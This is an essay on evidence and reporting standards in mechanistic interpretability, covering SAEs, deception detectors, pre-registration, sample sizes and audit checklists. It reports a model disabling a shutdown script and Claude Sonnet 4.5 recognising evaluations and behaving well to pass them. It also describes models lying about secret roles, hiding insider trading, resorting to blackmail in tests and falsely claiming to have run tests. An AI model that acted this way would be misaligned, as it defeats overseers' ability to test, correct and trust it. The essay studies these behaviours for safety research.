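
In the tiny network with units A and B, forcing A to 1 changes the output, but this doesn't establish that A is the only route from input to output. To make that causal claim, the researcher has to assume that there is no second route, or test for one. Such conditions are called identification assumptions, because a cause can be identified from the data only if they hold. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined whether papers state them.

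Lin and Liu chose ten papers on circuits, SAEs, probing and related methods, and one person coded each paper by a written set of rules. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed such assumptions in part, and four didn't state any. Five papers treated a score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without separately stating what else had to be true. Three more did this with some caveats. The other two, both mainly about how methods fail, kept the score and the assumptions separate. Lin and Liu stress that they picked the papers deliberately, so the counts don't measure how common the problem is.

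Some of the coding seems harsh. Lin and Liu record no falsifiability test for Wang and colleagues' circuit, but the team's completeness test could have counted against the circuit, and for some sets of heads it did. Lin and Liu also write that Wang's team patched ten attention heads, though the circuit has 26, and that Bricken and colleagues studied GPT-2, though they used a one-layer model. These slips don't affect the finding that no paper had a dedicated section, but they make the finer judgements less trustworthy.

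In a larger check, two people independently coded 30 papers using only the title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. They again found no paper with a section on assumptions, but this means little because an abstract doesn't show which sections a paper has. Either 19 or 26 papers counted as relying on a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. Agreement between the coders, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.43 for this judgement and only 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions.

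The lower count varied by method, from all six SAE papers to two of the seven activation patching papers. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about patching have made its users more careful. Seven abstracts are weak evidence for that, but if they are right, criticism has improved practice in at least one part of the field.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, covered many more papers in less depth. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explaining AI models, from three large conferences in 2023 and 2024. Based on the model's answers, 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method, 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, and 11 per cent included a user study. When the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, they agreed with the model on 88 per cent. A 12 per cent error rate is about as large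 as the share of papers with user studies, so that share could be far off, but such errors could hardly change the finding that most papers proposed a new method. Only about a fifth of the papers were on mechanistic interpretability.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used such methods, mostly older ones that trace an output back to the input. Twenty-six said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. But fifteen said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. These reports of being helped are weak evidence that the explanations were right.

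### Five disappointments

Hendrycks and Hiscott base much of their case on the field's record. They write that findings have repeatedly caused excitement over the past decade and a half, but that none has lasted and the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". They give five examples: feature visualisation, saliency maps, the search for sentences that activate neurons in BERT, the circuit in Chinchilla, and SAEs.

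The examples differ in kind. Saliency maps fit the description best, since some barely changed when researchers randomised the network. In the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, feature visualisations helped people, but less than ordinary photographs did. The BERT paper was itself a warning about a method. Lieberum and colleagues called their Chinchilla results noisy when they published them, so no retraction was needed.

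Interpretability researchers also did most of this debunking themselves, as one would expect in a healthy science. But new methods should also avoid the mistakes of earlier ones, and researchers have often had to relearn the same lesson. Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps on random networks in 2018, but the similar test of SAEs by Heap and colleagues came only in 2025. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 how misleading a neuron's top sentences can be, yet two years later OpenAI was generating labels from top passages. Researchers have sometimes applied earlier lessons. Knowledge of the backup heads in GPT-2 Small helped Lieberum's team make sense of Chinchilla, and Lindsey and colleagues published a rough success rate.

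Hendrycks and Hiscott also chose their five examples without saying how many methods they considered. A list of failures chosen this way can't show that nothing has lasted. They prefer representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons instead of looking for individual parts. Hendrycks helped develop it, and the article lists the approach's successes, such as making models more honest, without giving failure rates or baselines. Difference in means, a simple method of this kind, did far worse than prompting in *AxBench*.

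Their theoretical argument doesn't depend on examples. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. That much compression must lose detail, including the rare cases where models are most likely to be dangerous. This is a strong objection to promising a short explanation of a whole model. It is weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, because most of the weights may be irrelevant to that behaviour. The modular addition formula, for example, is short and still covers every input. But the objection holds for an auditor who wants to rule out all dangerous behaviour, because she needs the rare cases.

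### A list of successes

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts answers the charge that interpretability hasn't improved any models with a list of examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new analysis method to find an image classifier that beat the existing ones. The discovery of induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, led to better versions of a rival to the transformer. Studying how transformers keep track of word order helped researchers design models that can read much longer texts. Potts says the list could be very long.

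These cases refute the claim that interpretability never leads to improvements. They don't show how often it does, because Potts chose them for having worked, and adding more cases chosen the same way wouldn't change that. He has also contributed to research on one of his examples, causal abstraction. A fairer test would start with a list of major improvements to AI models, drawn up by someone with no stake in the answer, and count how many began with a study of the model's internals. Whoever ran the test would also have to consider whether engineers would have found the same improvements by trial and error.

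The count would depend on what qualifies as interpretability. When Potts discusses improvements, he includes informal analysis based on intuition and trial and error, but he is stricter about safety. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users. By his account, people noticed this from the model's behaviour, traced the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit or a set of activations responsible. He concludes that he has no safety success story to point to, although he could have counted this one under his broader definition.

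### Judging research before it has a use

Doubts about the safety benefits of interpretability are older than the disappointment with SAEs. Nanda had listed 20 ways interpretability might reduce risks from AI, and by 2023 critics were disputing most of them. One hope was that studying today's models would help people predict future ones, but critics replied that interpretability had so far explained surprising abilities only after people had discovered them by other means. Another was that auditors could catch a deceptive model by examining its internals. Critics replied that a model would probably have to write out its reasoning to carry out a complicated plan, and that reading this text would be much easier.

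Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks it is a mistake to judge basic science this way. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will change the world. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them.

Newton and Darwin are chosen examples too, since people remember them because their work succeeded and have forgotten most of the curious people whose questions led nowhere. Ngo's argument also supports every kind of basic research equally, so it can't show that a young researcher should choose interpretability over another theory of deep learning. Ngo is right that a lack of foreseeable uses is weak evidence against a new science. But Newton's theory also made predictions about planets that astronomers could check,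 whether or not anyone had a use for them, and interpretability can be held to that standard now.

In most machine learning research, benchmarks provide a further safeguard. When someone claims to have a better image classifier, others can test it on a public set of labelled images and soon find out if the claim is wrong. Researchers can therefore make progress even with weak statistics. Interpretability has benchmarks for some of its uses, such as *AxBench* for steering, but no accepted score for how well someone understands a network, so its researchers need to be stricter about evidence.

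Without such a score, researchers can keep believing a plausible story for a long time. Researchers applied the standard tools of neuroscience to an old microprocessor whose design is fully known. They removed parts to see what broke and looked for patterns in the chip's activity. The results looked reasonable but did not explain how the chip works.

One remedy is to build networks with known mechanisms and score methods on how well they recover those mechanisms. But researchers can't be sure which mechanism a normally trained network has learned, and a network forced to use a particular mechanism may not resemble a normal one. Such tests can still expose bad methods, as toy tasks do.

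### DeepMind's change of direction

Nanda describes how the lack of a meaningful score affected his own team. In the first half of 2024, the team tried to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. The numbers improved, but he doesn't think he learned much. Perfect reconstruction would have been a great result, but nobody could say how much a slightly smaller error mattered. The team learned more once it tested SAEs on specific tasks. SAEs did worse than simpler methods when the researchers already knew which concept they were looking for, but did well at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of.

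The team now starts from a long-term goal and chooses a proxy task that can be measured on current models and should indicate progress towards that goal. It tries the simplest methods first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that the computer would shut down before it had finished. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown came first, the model always complied. They stopped there, without examining its internals. This supports the critics who expected written reasoning to be easier to use than internals, at least for a model that isn't hiding anything.

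Google DeepMind also tells researchers to be wary of toy models, very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, and purpose-built model organisms. It thinks these differ enough from advanced models that studying them may only uncover quirks. It accepts such work but demands a more convincing reason for it. Casper makes a similar complaint about streetlight research.

The new approach has its own selection problems. For projects that begin with open exploration, Google DeepMind lets researchers choose the proxy task after they have an insight. Someone who considers ten tasks will probably find one on which the insight looks useful, even if it isn't. The team also aims to find out within about two weeks whether a project is promising, and to drop it if not. That is a sensible use of time, but unless someone keeps a public record of the dropped projects, the published ones will again make the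 approach look more reliable than it is.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that if researchers pursue both understanding and measurable results, the results will crowd out the understanding. It gives the example of tools that translate a model's activations into sentences. Nobody can trace which part of the activations led to a given sentence, and the tool may invent thoughts that the model never had. Google DeepMind concedes part of this point, warning that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss real deception.

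Reports of the change can make it sound more final than it is. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead". The team itself says only that complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach, and adds that it can't rule out success and doesn't want everyone to stop trying. Not everyone else in the field has followed DeepMind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six current approaches, and says it is unclear whether present methods are good enough to deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss.

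### When a decision about safety depends on the evidence

A few months after Potts wrote that he had no safety success to point to, Google DeepMind suggested Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a candidate. In Anthropic's usual pre-release tests, the model's rate of misbehaviour had dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey took the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and subtracted those on a prompt about talking to a real user. When the team removed the resulting direction from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

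This use of the model's internals mattered for a real product. It isn't a success for reverse engineering, though, because the direction came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of work on them.

The 8 per cent figure depends on which steering direction the researchers use. Google DeepMind reports that several directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but did not make it resort to blackmail in the test scenarios. Someone who kept trying directions until the model misbehaved would therefore be selecting for misbehaviour. Steering can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to tests, and a comparison with random directions of the same size would help to separate out that effect. Even without an exact rate, Anthropic could still learn that it couldn't take the zero at face value.

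An unreliable method can still give a useful warning, but an all-clear asks much more of it. If an auditor finds nothing, her conclusion depends entirely on how often the method would have found a hidden goal that was there. Say that one model in ten has such a goal, and that the method never raises a false alarm. If it catches 95 per cent of hidden goals, the chance that a cleared model has one is

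0.1 × 0.05 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.6 per cent

If it catches only half of them, the chance is 5.3 per cent, almost ten times as high. A developer who takes the detection rate from published successes could believe the lower figure when the higher one is true, and release a model she would otherwise have held back. She might also cut back on other tests that would have found the problem.

Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would for now rely mainly on large, diverse teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, partly to strengthen those tests and partly to prepare for when they stop working. One set of tests had already stopped working on Sonnet 4.5, because the model could recognize them as tests.

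## How to plan, report and check a demonstration

A researcher can measure how often her method catches a fault only if she plans the study for it. Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that a researcher finds an SAE feature that seems to detect deception, and drafts this abstract:

> We identify a feature in a language model that detects deception. It activates when the model hides its role in a party game, conceals insider trading, and denies a fault in a car it is selling. Suppressing the feature makes the model honest.

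All of this may be true of the conversations she looked at. But readers can't tell how many lies the feature missed, how often it activated on honest answers, or how many other features she tried.

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 language models in a game that each could win by lying about its secret role. In a Gemma model, SAE features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during most of the lies. In a Llama model, the team turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, but the model kept lying. Adjusting a banana feature in the same way did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

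The team calls these findings preliminary and ran only 2 to 30 games with each model. Readers can also infer little about how often the models lie from the headline result that all 38 lied at least once. A model that lies in one game out of ten has a 96 per cent chance of lying at least once in 30 games.

### Exploring first

The researcher should start by exploring freely and keeping notes. She can browse features, change prompts and follow hunches. This stage gives her a hypothesis, which she can't confirm with the data that suggested it.

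Say the SAE has 16,000 features and she compares five lies with five honest answers. There are 252 ways to pick five answers out of ten, so a feature unrelated to lying has a 1 in 252 chance of activating more strongly on every lie than on any honest answer. About 63 unrelated features would pass this test by chance, though fewer would in practice because most features are inactive on most text. Enkhbayar points out that interventions on thousands of features have the same problem.

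Her rule for ranking the features matters too. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes two rules that went wrong on small language models. Ranking features by how often they activate selected ones that are always on, and the top word for every one of them was "the". The other rule takes how common a word is where the feature activates and divides it by how common the word is overall. Suppose a feature activates on 5 words out of 100,000. If these are all five occurrences of a rare word, the score is

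(5/5) / (5/100,000) = 20,000

If the rare word occurs only once, and the feature activates on it and on four unrelated words, the score is

(1/5) / (1/100,000) = 20,000

This rule can't distinguish five hits from one, and it favours features that hardly ever activate.

The same study split its 1,200 text sequences into 60 per cent for training the SAE, 20 per cent for selecting features and 20 per cent for testing them. The researcher should likewise set aside her test conversations before she starts browsing. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which applies SAEs to a physics network, gives useful names to the stages. A feature that ranks highly for some property on one set of data is a "candidate", as the deception feature is so far. It becomes "validated" if it also passes on a second set and against matched controls, and "causal" only if intervening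 on it also has the expected effect.

### Writing the plan

Before the test, she writes down what she is claiming. "Detects deception" is too vague, because a false answer may be a mistake. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. She therefore claims only to detect lies, and counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts a fact in the model's instructions and the model states that fact correctly when it has no reason to hide it. This definition includes lies that the rules of a game invite, which some readers won't regard as real deception, but they can see what she counted.

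The population is every answer this model gives in four situations: the game, the insider trading, the car sale and a job interview in which it hides that it was fired. She will draw the lies at random from a large pool of these answers.

She also needs honest answers, chosen to rule out other reasons the feature might be active. In a second test, with 149 prompts about insider trading, DeLeeuw and colleagues found SAE features that separated the conversations in which the model made the trade from those in which it refused. The best of these had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". Such features should be more active whenever a model places a trade, whether or not it deceives anyone. The researcher therefore takes half of her honest answers from the same four situations, with the reason to lie removed. The other half are honest answers about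 deceit, such as summaries of spy novels, in case the feature responds to the topic.

The measures are the shares of lies and of honest answers that the feature flags at an activation threshold she has already fixed. She decides that a useful monitor must catch at least 80 per cent of lies and flag at most 5 per cent of honest answers. If the test doesn't support both figures with 95 per cent confidence, the claim fails.

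The plan also needs a baseline, and the obvious one here is a probe trained on the exploration conversations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared deception detectors built on SAE features with ones built on raw activations in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. On most datasets the SAE detectors scored the same or slightly lower, though they improved some scores on prompts that pushed the model towards harm.

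Finally, she explains that she chose the task and model for convenience, since the model is open, someone has already trained an SAE on it, and the lies are easy to label. She could have used a model organism with a planted tendency to deceive, but then the result might depend on how she planted it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour for *AuditBench*, and found that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour.

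She holds back a fifth situation to learn whether the feature works outside the ones she chose. In it, the model reports on its own programming work and may claim to have run tests that it never ran. She doesn't look at these conversations until the end.

### How many cases to draw

The number of random cases she needs depends on the rate she wants to claim and on how many failures turn up. These are the smallest samples that support each rate with 95 per cent confidence:

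| Claimed success rate | No failures | One failure | Five failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80 per cent | 14 | 22 | 50 |
| At least 90 per cent | 29 | 46 | 103 |
| At least 95 per cent | 59 | 93 | 208 |

The first column is the exact version of the rule of three, and the others follow from the same reasoning. For example, if the true rate were only 80 per cent, the chance of five or fewer failures in 50 cases would be just under 5 per cent. She has to fix the sample size in advance, because adding cases until the result passes would give her many chances to pass by luck.

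A small sample can also lead her to reject a good feature. If the feature catches 90 per cent of lies, a test with 50 lies would produce more than five failures 38 per cent of the time. With 100 lies she can allow 13 failures, which reduces the risk of rejecting the feature to 12 per cent, so she plans to use that sample size and threshold. She also plans to draw 208 honest answers and allow five false alarms.

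If she wanted to estimate a rate p to within a margin m, instead of testing it against a target, she would need about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

cases. For a rate near 90 per cent and a margin of 3 percentage points, that is about 385.

### Keeping a record

While she works, she writes down everything she tries, including what she drops. A selection record can be very short:

| Stage | Examined | Kept |
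|---|---|---|
| Features ranked on the exploration conversations | 16,000 | 40 |
| Features whose strongest passages she read | 40 | 12 |
| Features she tried on more exploration conversations | 12 | 1 |
| Answers generated for the final test | 1,400 | 1,150 |

Below the table she notes that she tried two layers, three ranking rules and four activation thresholds, and that she discarded 250 answers because nobody could tell whether they were lies. Discards can distort a result if they are uneven, as they were between metrics in Mahale's study of circuits. He published the counts, so readers can see how much his results depend on one metric.

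A researcher may have to change her plan if it goes wrong. Mahale recorded each change in an append-only file, with the date and whether he had already seen the result it affected.

### Writing the report

In the final test, the feature flags 71 of the 100 lies, well short of 87. It flags 29 of 30 lies in the game, where she first noticed it, but only 8 of 21 in the job interview. It also flags 19 of the 208 honest answers, and 16 of those are about deceit in stories. On the programming reports she held back, it flags 9 of 40 lies. The probe flags 88 of the 100 lies and four honest answers. When she suppresses the feature, 34 of the 100 lies disappear, but 30 disappear when she suppresses a random feature equally strongly, mostly because the answers become garbled.

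The abstract now reads:

> We searched 16,000 SAE features for one that is active when a language model contradicts a fact in its instructions. We tested the best candidate on new conversations, using a threshold we fixed beforehand. It flagged 71 of 100 randomly chosen lies (95 per cent interval 61 to 79) and 19 of 208 honest answers (6 to 14 per cent). Both rates missed our targets. In a situation we had held back, it flagged 9 of 40 lies. A standard probe flagged 88 of the 100 lies, with fewer false alarms. Suppressing the feature stopped about as many lies as suppressing a random feature. These results cover one model, one SAE and five situations that we chose.

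The three examples from the first draft can stay in the paper, since they help readers understand what the feature responds to. She prints six randomly drawn lies beside them, in the same format. She should expect the feature to miss about two of the six. She puts all 348 test answers and the random seed online so that anyone can repeat the draw.

She also shouldn't claim that these figures apply to ordinary use. The feature flagged only about 3 per cent of honest answers from the same four situations. But if one answer in a hundred were a lie, and both rates stayed the same, only about one in five flagged answers would be a lie. She doesn't know how common lies are in ordinary use, or whether they resemble the ones she tested.

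### What the published proposals would catch

So far, readers have only her word that 87 was the target before she saw 71. Pre-registration would settle this, because she would publish a dated plan before running the test. Pre-registration needn't slow down computational research. Mahale fixed his thresholds on 6 August 2026 and dated his paper 12 August. He also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome, so that he couldn't present either as a surprise. He reported that the results contradicted one of his registered predictions, which was that the circuits he found would be no more or less consistent than random ones.

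Pre-registration doesn't fix a poor measure, though. Mahale also predicted that the descriptions of his circuits would disagree more often than their behaviour did, by over 10 percentage points. The gap was 33 points on the registered measure, but among circuits of equal size it fell short of 10 points at six of the ten sizes. He published both results, and the comparison at equal sizes is more informative. Pre-registration also doesn't stop a dishonest researcher from running the study in secret and registering the plan afterwards.

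A blind challenge addresses a different weakness. The researcher wrote her own test, and may have made the lies easy to detect without meaning to. An outsider could write the conversations and reveal the labels only after she has submitted her flags. Casper's two puzzles worked roughly like this. He and others later ran a larger contest, in which entrants submitted methods for helping ordinary people recognise Trojans planted in image networks. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that the entries set a new record on the earlier Trojan benchmark, but that helping people diagnose Trojans reliably is still hard. The organiser of such a contest chooses the task, so the result can still be a streetlight demonstration if the organiser plants only easy flaws.

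*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a reporting workflow that would make the researcher examine rival explanations. She would state which behaviour and inputs she is explaining, what kinds of explanation she considered, and how she measures error. She would then report the error that remains under the best explanation, whether other explanations fit equally well, how uncertain the result is, and how it compares with a null model. She considered only single features in her study. If the best of them misses 29 lies in 100, perhaps no single feature represents deception in this model, and she should try combinations. For the null model, she could shuffle the labels "lie" and "honest" among the exploration conversations and repeat the whole search to see how good the best of 16,000 features looks by luck. She can do this without retraining, using the activations she has already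 stored. The workflow requires her to disclose her choice of task but, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't stop her from choosing one that favours her explanation.

Her first abstract ends with a causal claim, that suppressing the feature makes the model honest. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, would require five things of her paper. The abstract must make clear whether the claim is about a cause or only an association, and name the method that supports it. The paper must list its assumptions in a numbered section, test each core assumption or explain what would count against it, and discuss how the conclusion changes if one fails. One of her assumptions would be that suppression reduces lying without damaging the model in other ways. Writing this down would probably have led her to try random features much earlier.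 But the protocol would not have exposed the other 15,999 features, because a paper can state every causal assumption without reporting the search behind its result.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, offer a broader checklist. To avoid cherry-picking, they advise testing on random or complete sets of data and reporting negative cases. The checklist also includes null models, interventions and several training seeds. They want review to continue after publication, on a public platform where people can post replications, failures and partial results. Their main example is a pair of peer-reviewed papers, one of them *A Toy Model of Universality*, that gave conflicting explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper later found both partly right. In another case, someone retested the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John with causal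 scrubbing and recovered only a fraction of the original effect, but reported this in a forum comment, where few readers of the paper would see it. For the deception feature, continuing review could reveal faults that nobody planned to test for, such as a failure in French.

Lan and colleagues also built a small tool in which a language model checks a written explanation of a circuit for evidence on ten points. They tried it on a toy account of a circuit for indirect object identification. The account passed on eight points, including interventions, null models and not being cherry-picked. It failed on the other two because it didn't cover multiple seeds or explore what happens when several connections tie for removal. Either gap could mean that the circuit is one of many equally good ones. The tool checks only the text and doesn't rerun any experiments, so its verdict on cherry-picking depends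 on what the writer chose to include. One example also isn't enough to show how often the tool is wrong.

The same paper describes an invented medical audit that finds a problem reading the study alone would miss. The auditors repeat a patching study of a model that flags possible heart attacks, and the main results hold up. They then replace the study's metric, the probability of the answer "urgent", with the lead of "urgent" over "not urgent". Under the new metric, several components that had seemed important have little or no effect.

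### Costs and objections

The most serious objection is that rules like these could hinder discovery. Researchers can't pre-register findings they don't expect, and they will examine fewer features if they have to justify looking at each one. The proposals mostly accept this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that aims to generate hypotheses, and Lan and colleagues say that free exploration has been good for the field. But the exemption should depend on what a paper claims. An exploratory paper can report a promising candidate and the search that produced it. If its abstract says that the feature "detects deception", the authors should have tested that claim, because readers will assume they did.

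Confirmation also takes time and data. If checking one label takes three minutes, checking the 348 test answers takes about 17 hours. That is modest for a claim about safety, but sometimes the data don't exist. A team with ten confirmed cases of a model deceiving its developers has too few to hold half of them back for testing. It should publish all ten as case studies without estimating the rate.

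Authors can game checklists. Lin and Liu concede that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. The risk is greater now that a language model can write a plausible limitations section in seconds. Reviewers should give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake, such as a plan that a third party has dated, a published random seed, the full set of outputs, or labels that an outsider kept secret, than to a statement that the examples are representative.

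Lan and colleagues argue that even when a method succeeds in practice, somebody still has to define success and check that the benchmark resembles real use. This applies even if, as some engineers will say, it hardly matters how anyone found a feature so long as the monitor built on it catches lies. The first draft of the deception abstract, for example, reported a practical success based on three conversations.

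Page limits are a more ordinary obstacle. One striking feature makes a better figure than six random ones, two of which show nothing. Lan and colleagues note that negative results and replications often don't fit into papers, and that checking other people's work brings little prestige. They hope their platform's public records of reviews and partial results would give researchers some credit for such work, but they haven't yet shown that people would use the platform. The most important disclosures need little room. Researchers can write "We searched 16,000 features" in four words and link to the random cases online.

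### Questions for a paper that offers only examples

Readers often can't rerun a study, but they can check the paper for answers to a few questions or ask the authors. Without answers, they should assume only that the method worked on the cases shown.

- How many features, prompts and settings did the researchers try, and how did they choose the ones in the figures?
- Did they test the claim on data that had played no part in finding it?
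- What do cases drawn at random look like in the same format?
- How often does the unit respond when it shouldn't, including on text that merely mentions the concept?
- What result would have made them give up the claim, and did they write it down beforehand?
- Why did they choose this task and this model, and what happened on any others they tried?
- How well does a simple baseline do, and what does the same search find when the labels are shuffled?
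- If the paper says that a unit causes a behaviour, what happened when the researchers intervened on random units instead?
- Does the abstract claim that something can happen, that it usually happens or that it is useful, and which of these do the examples support?
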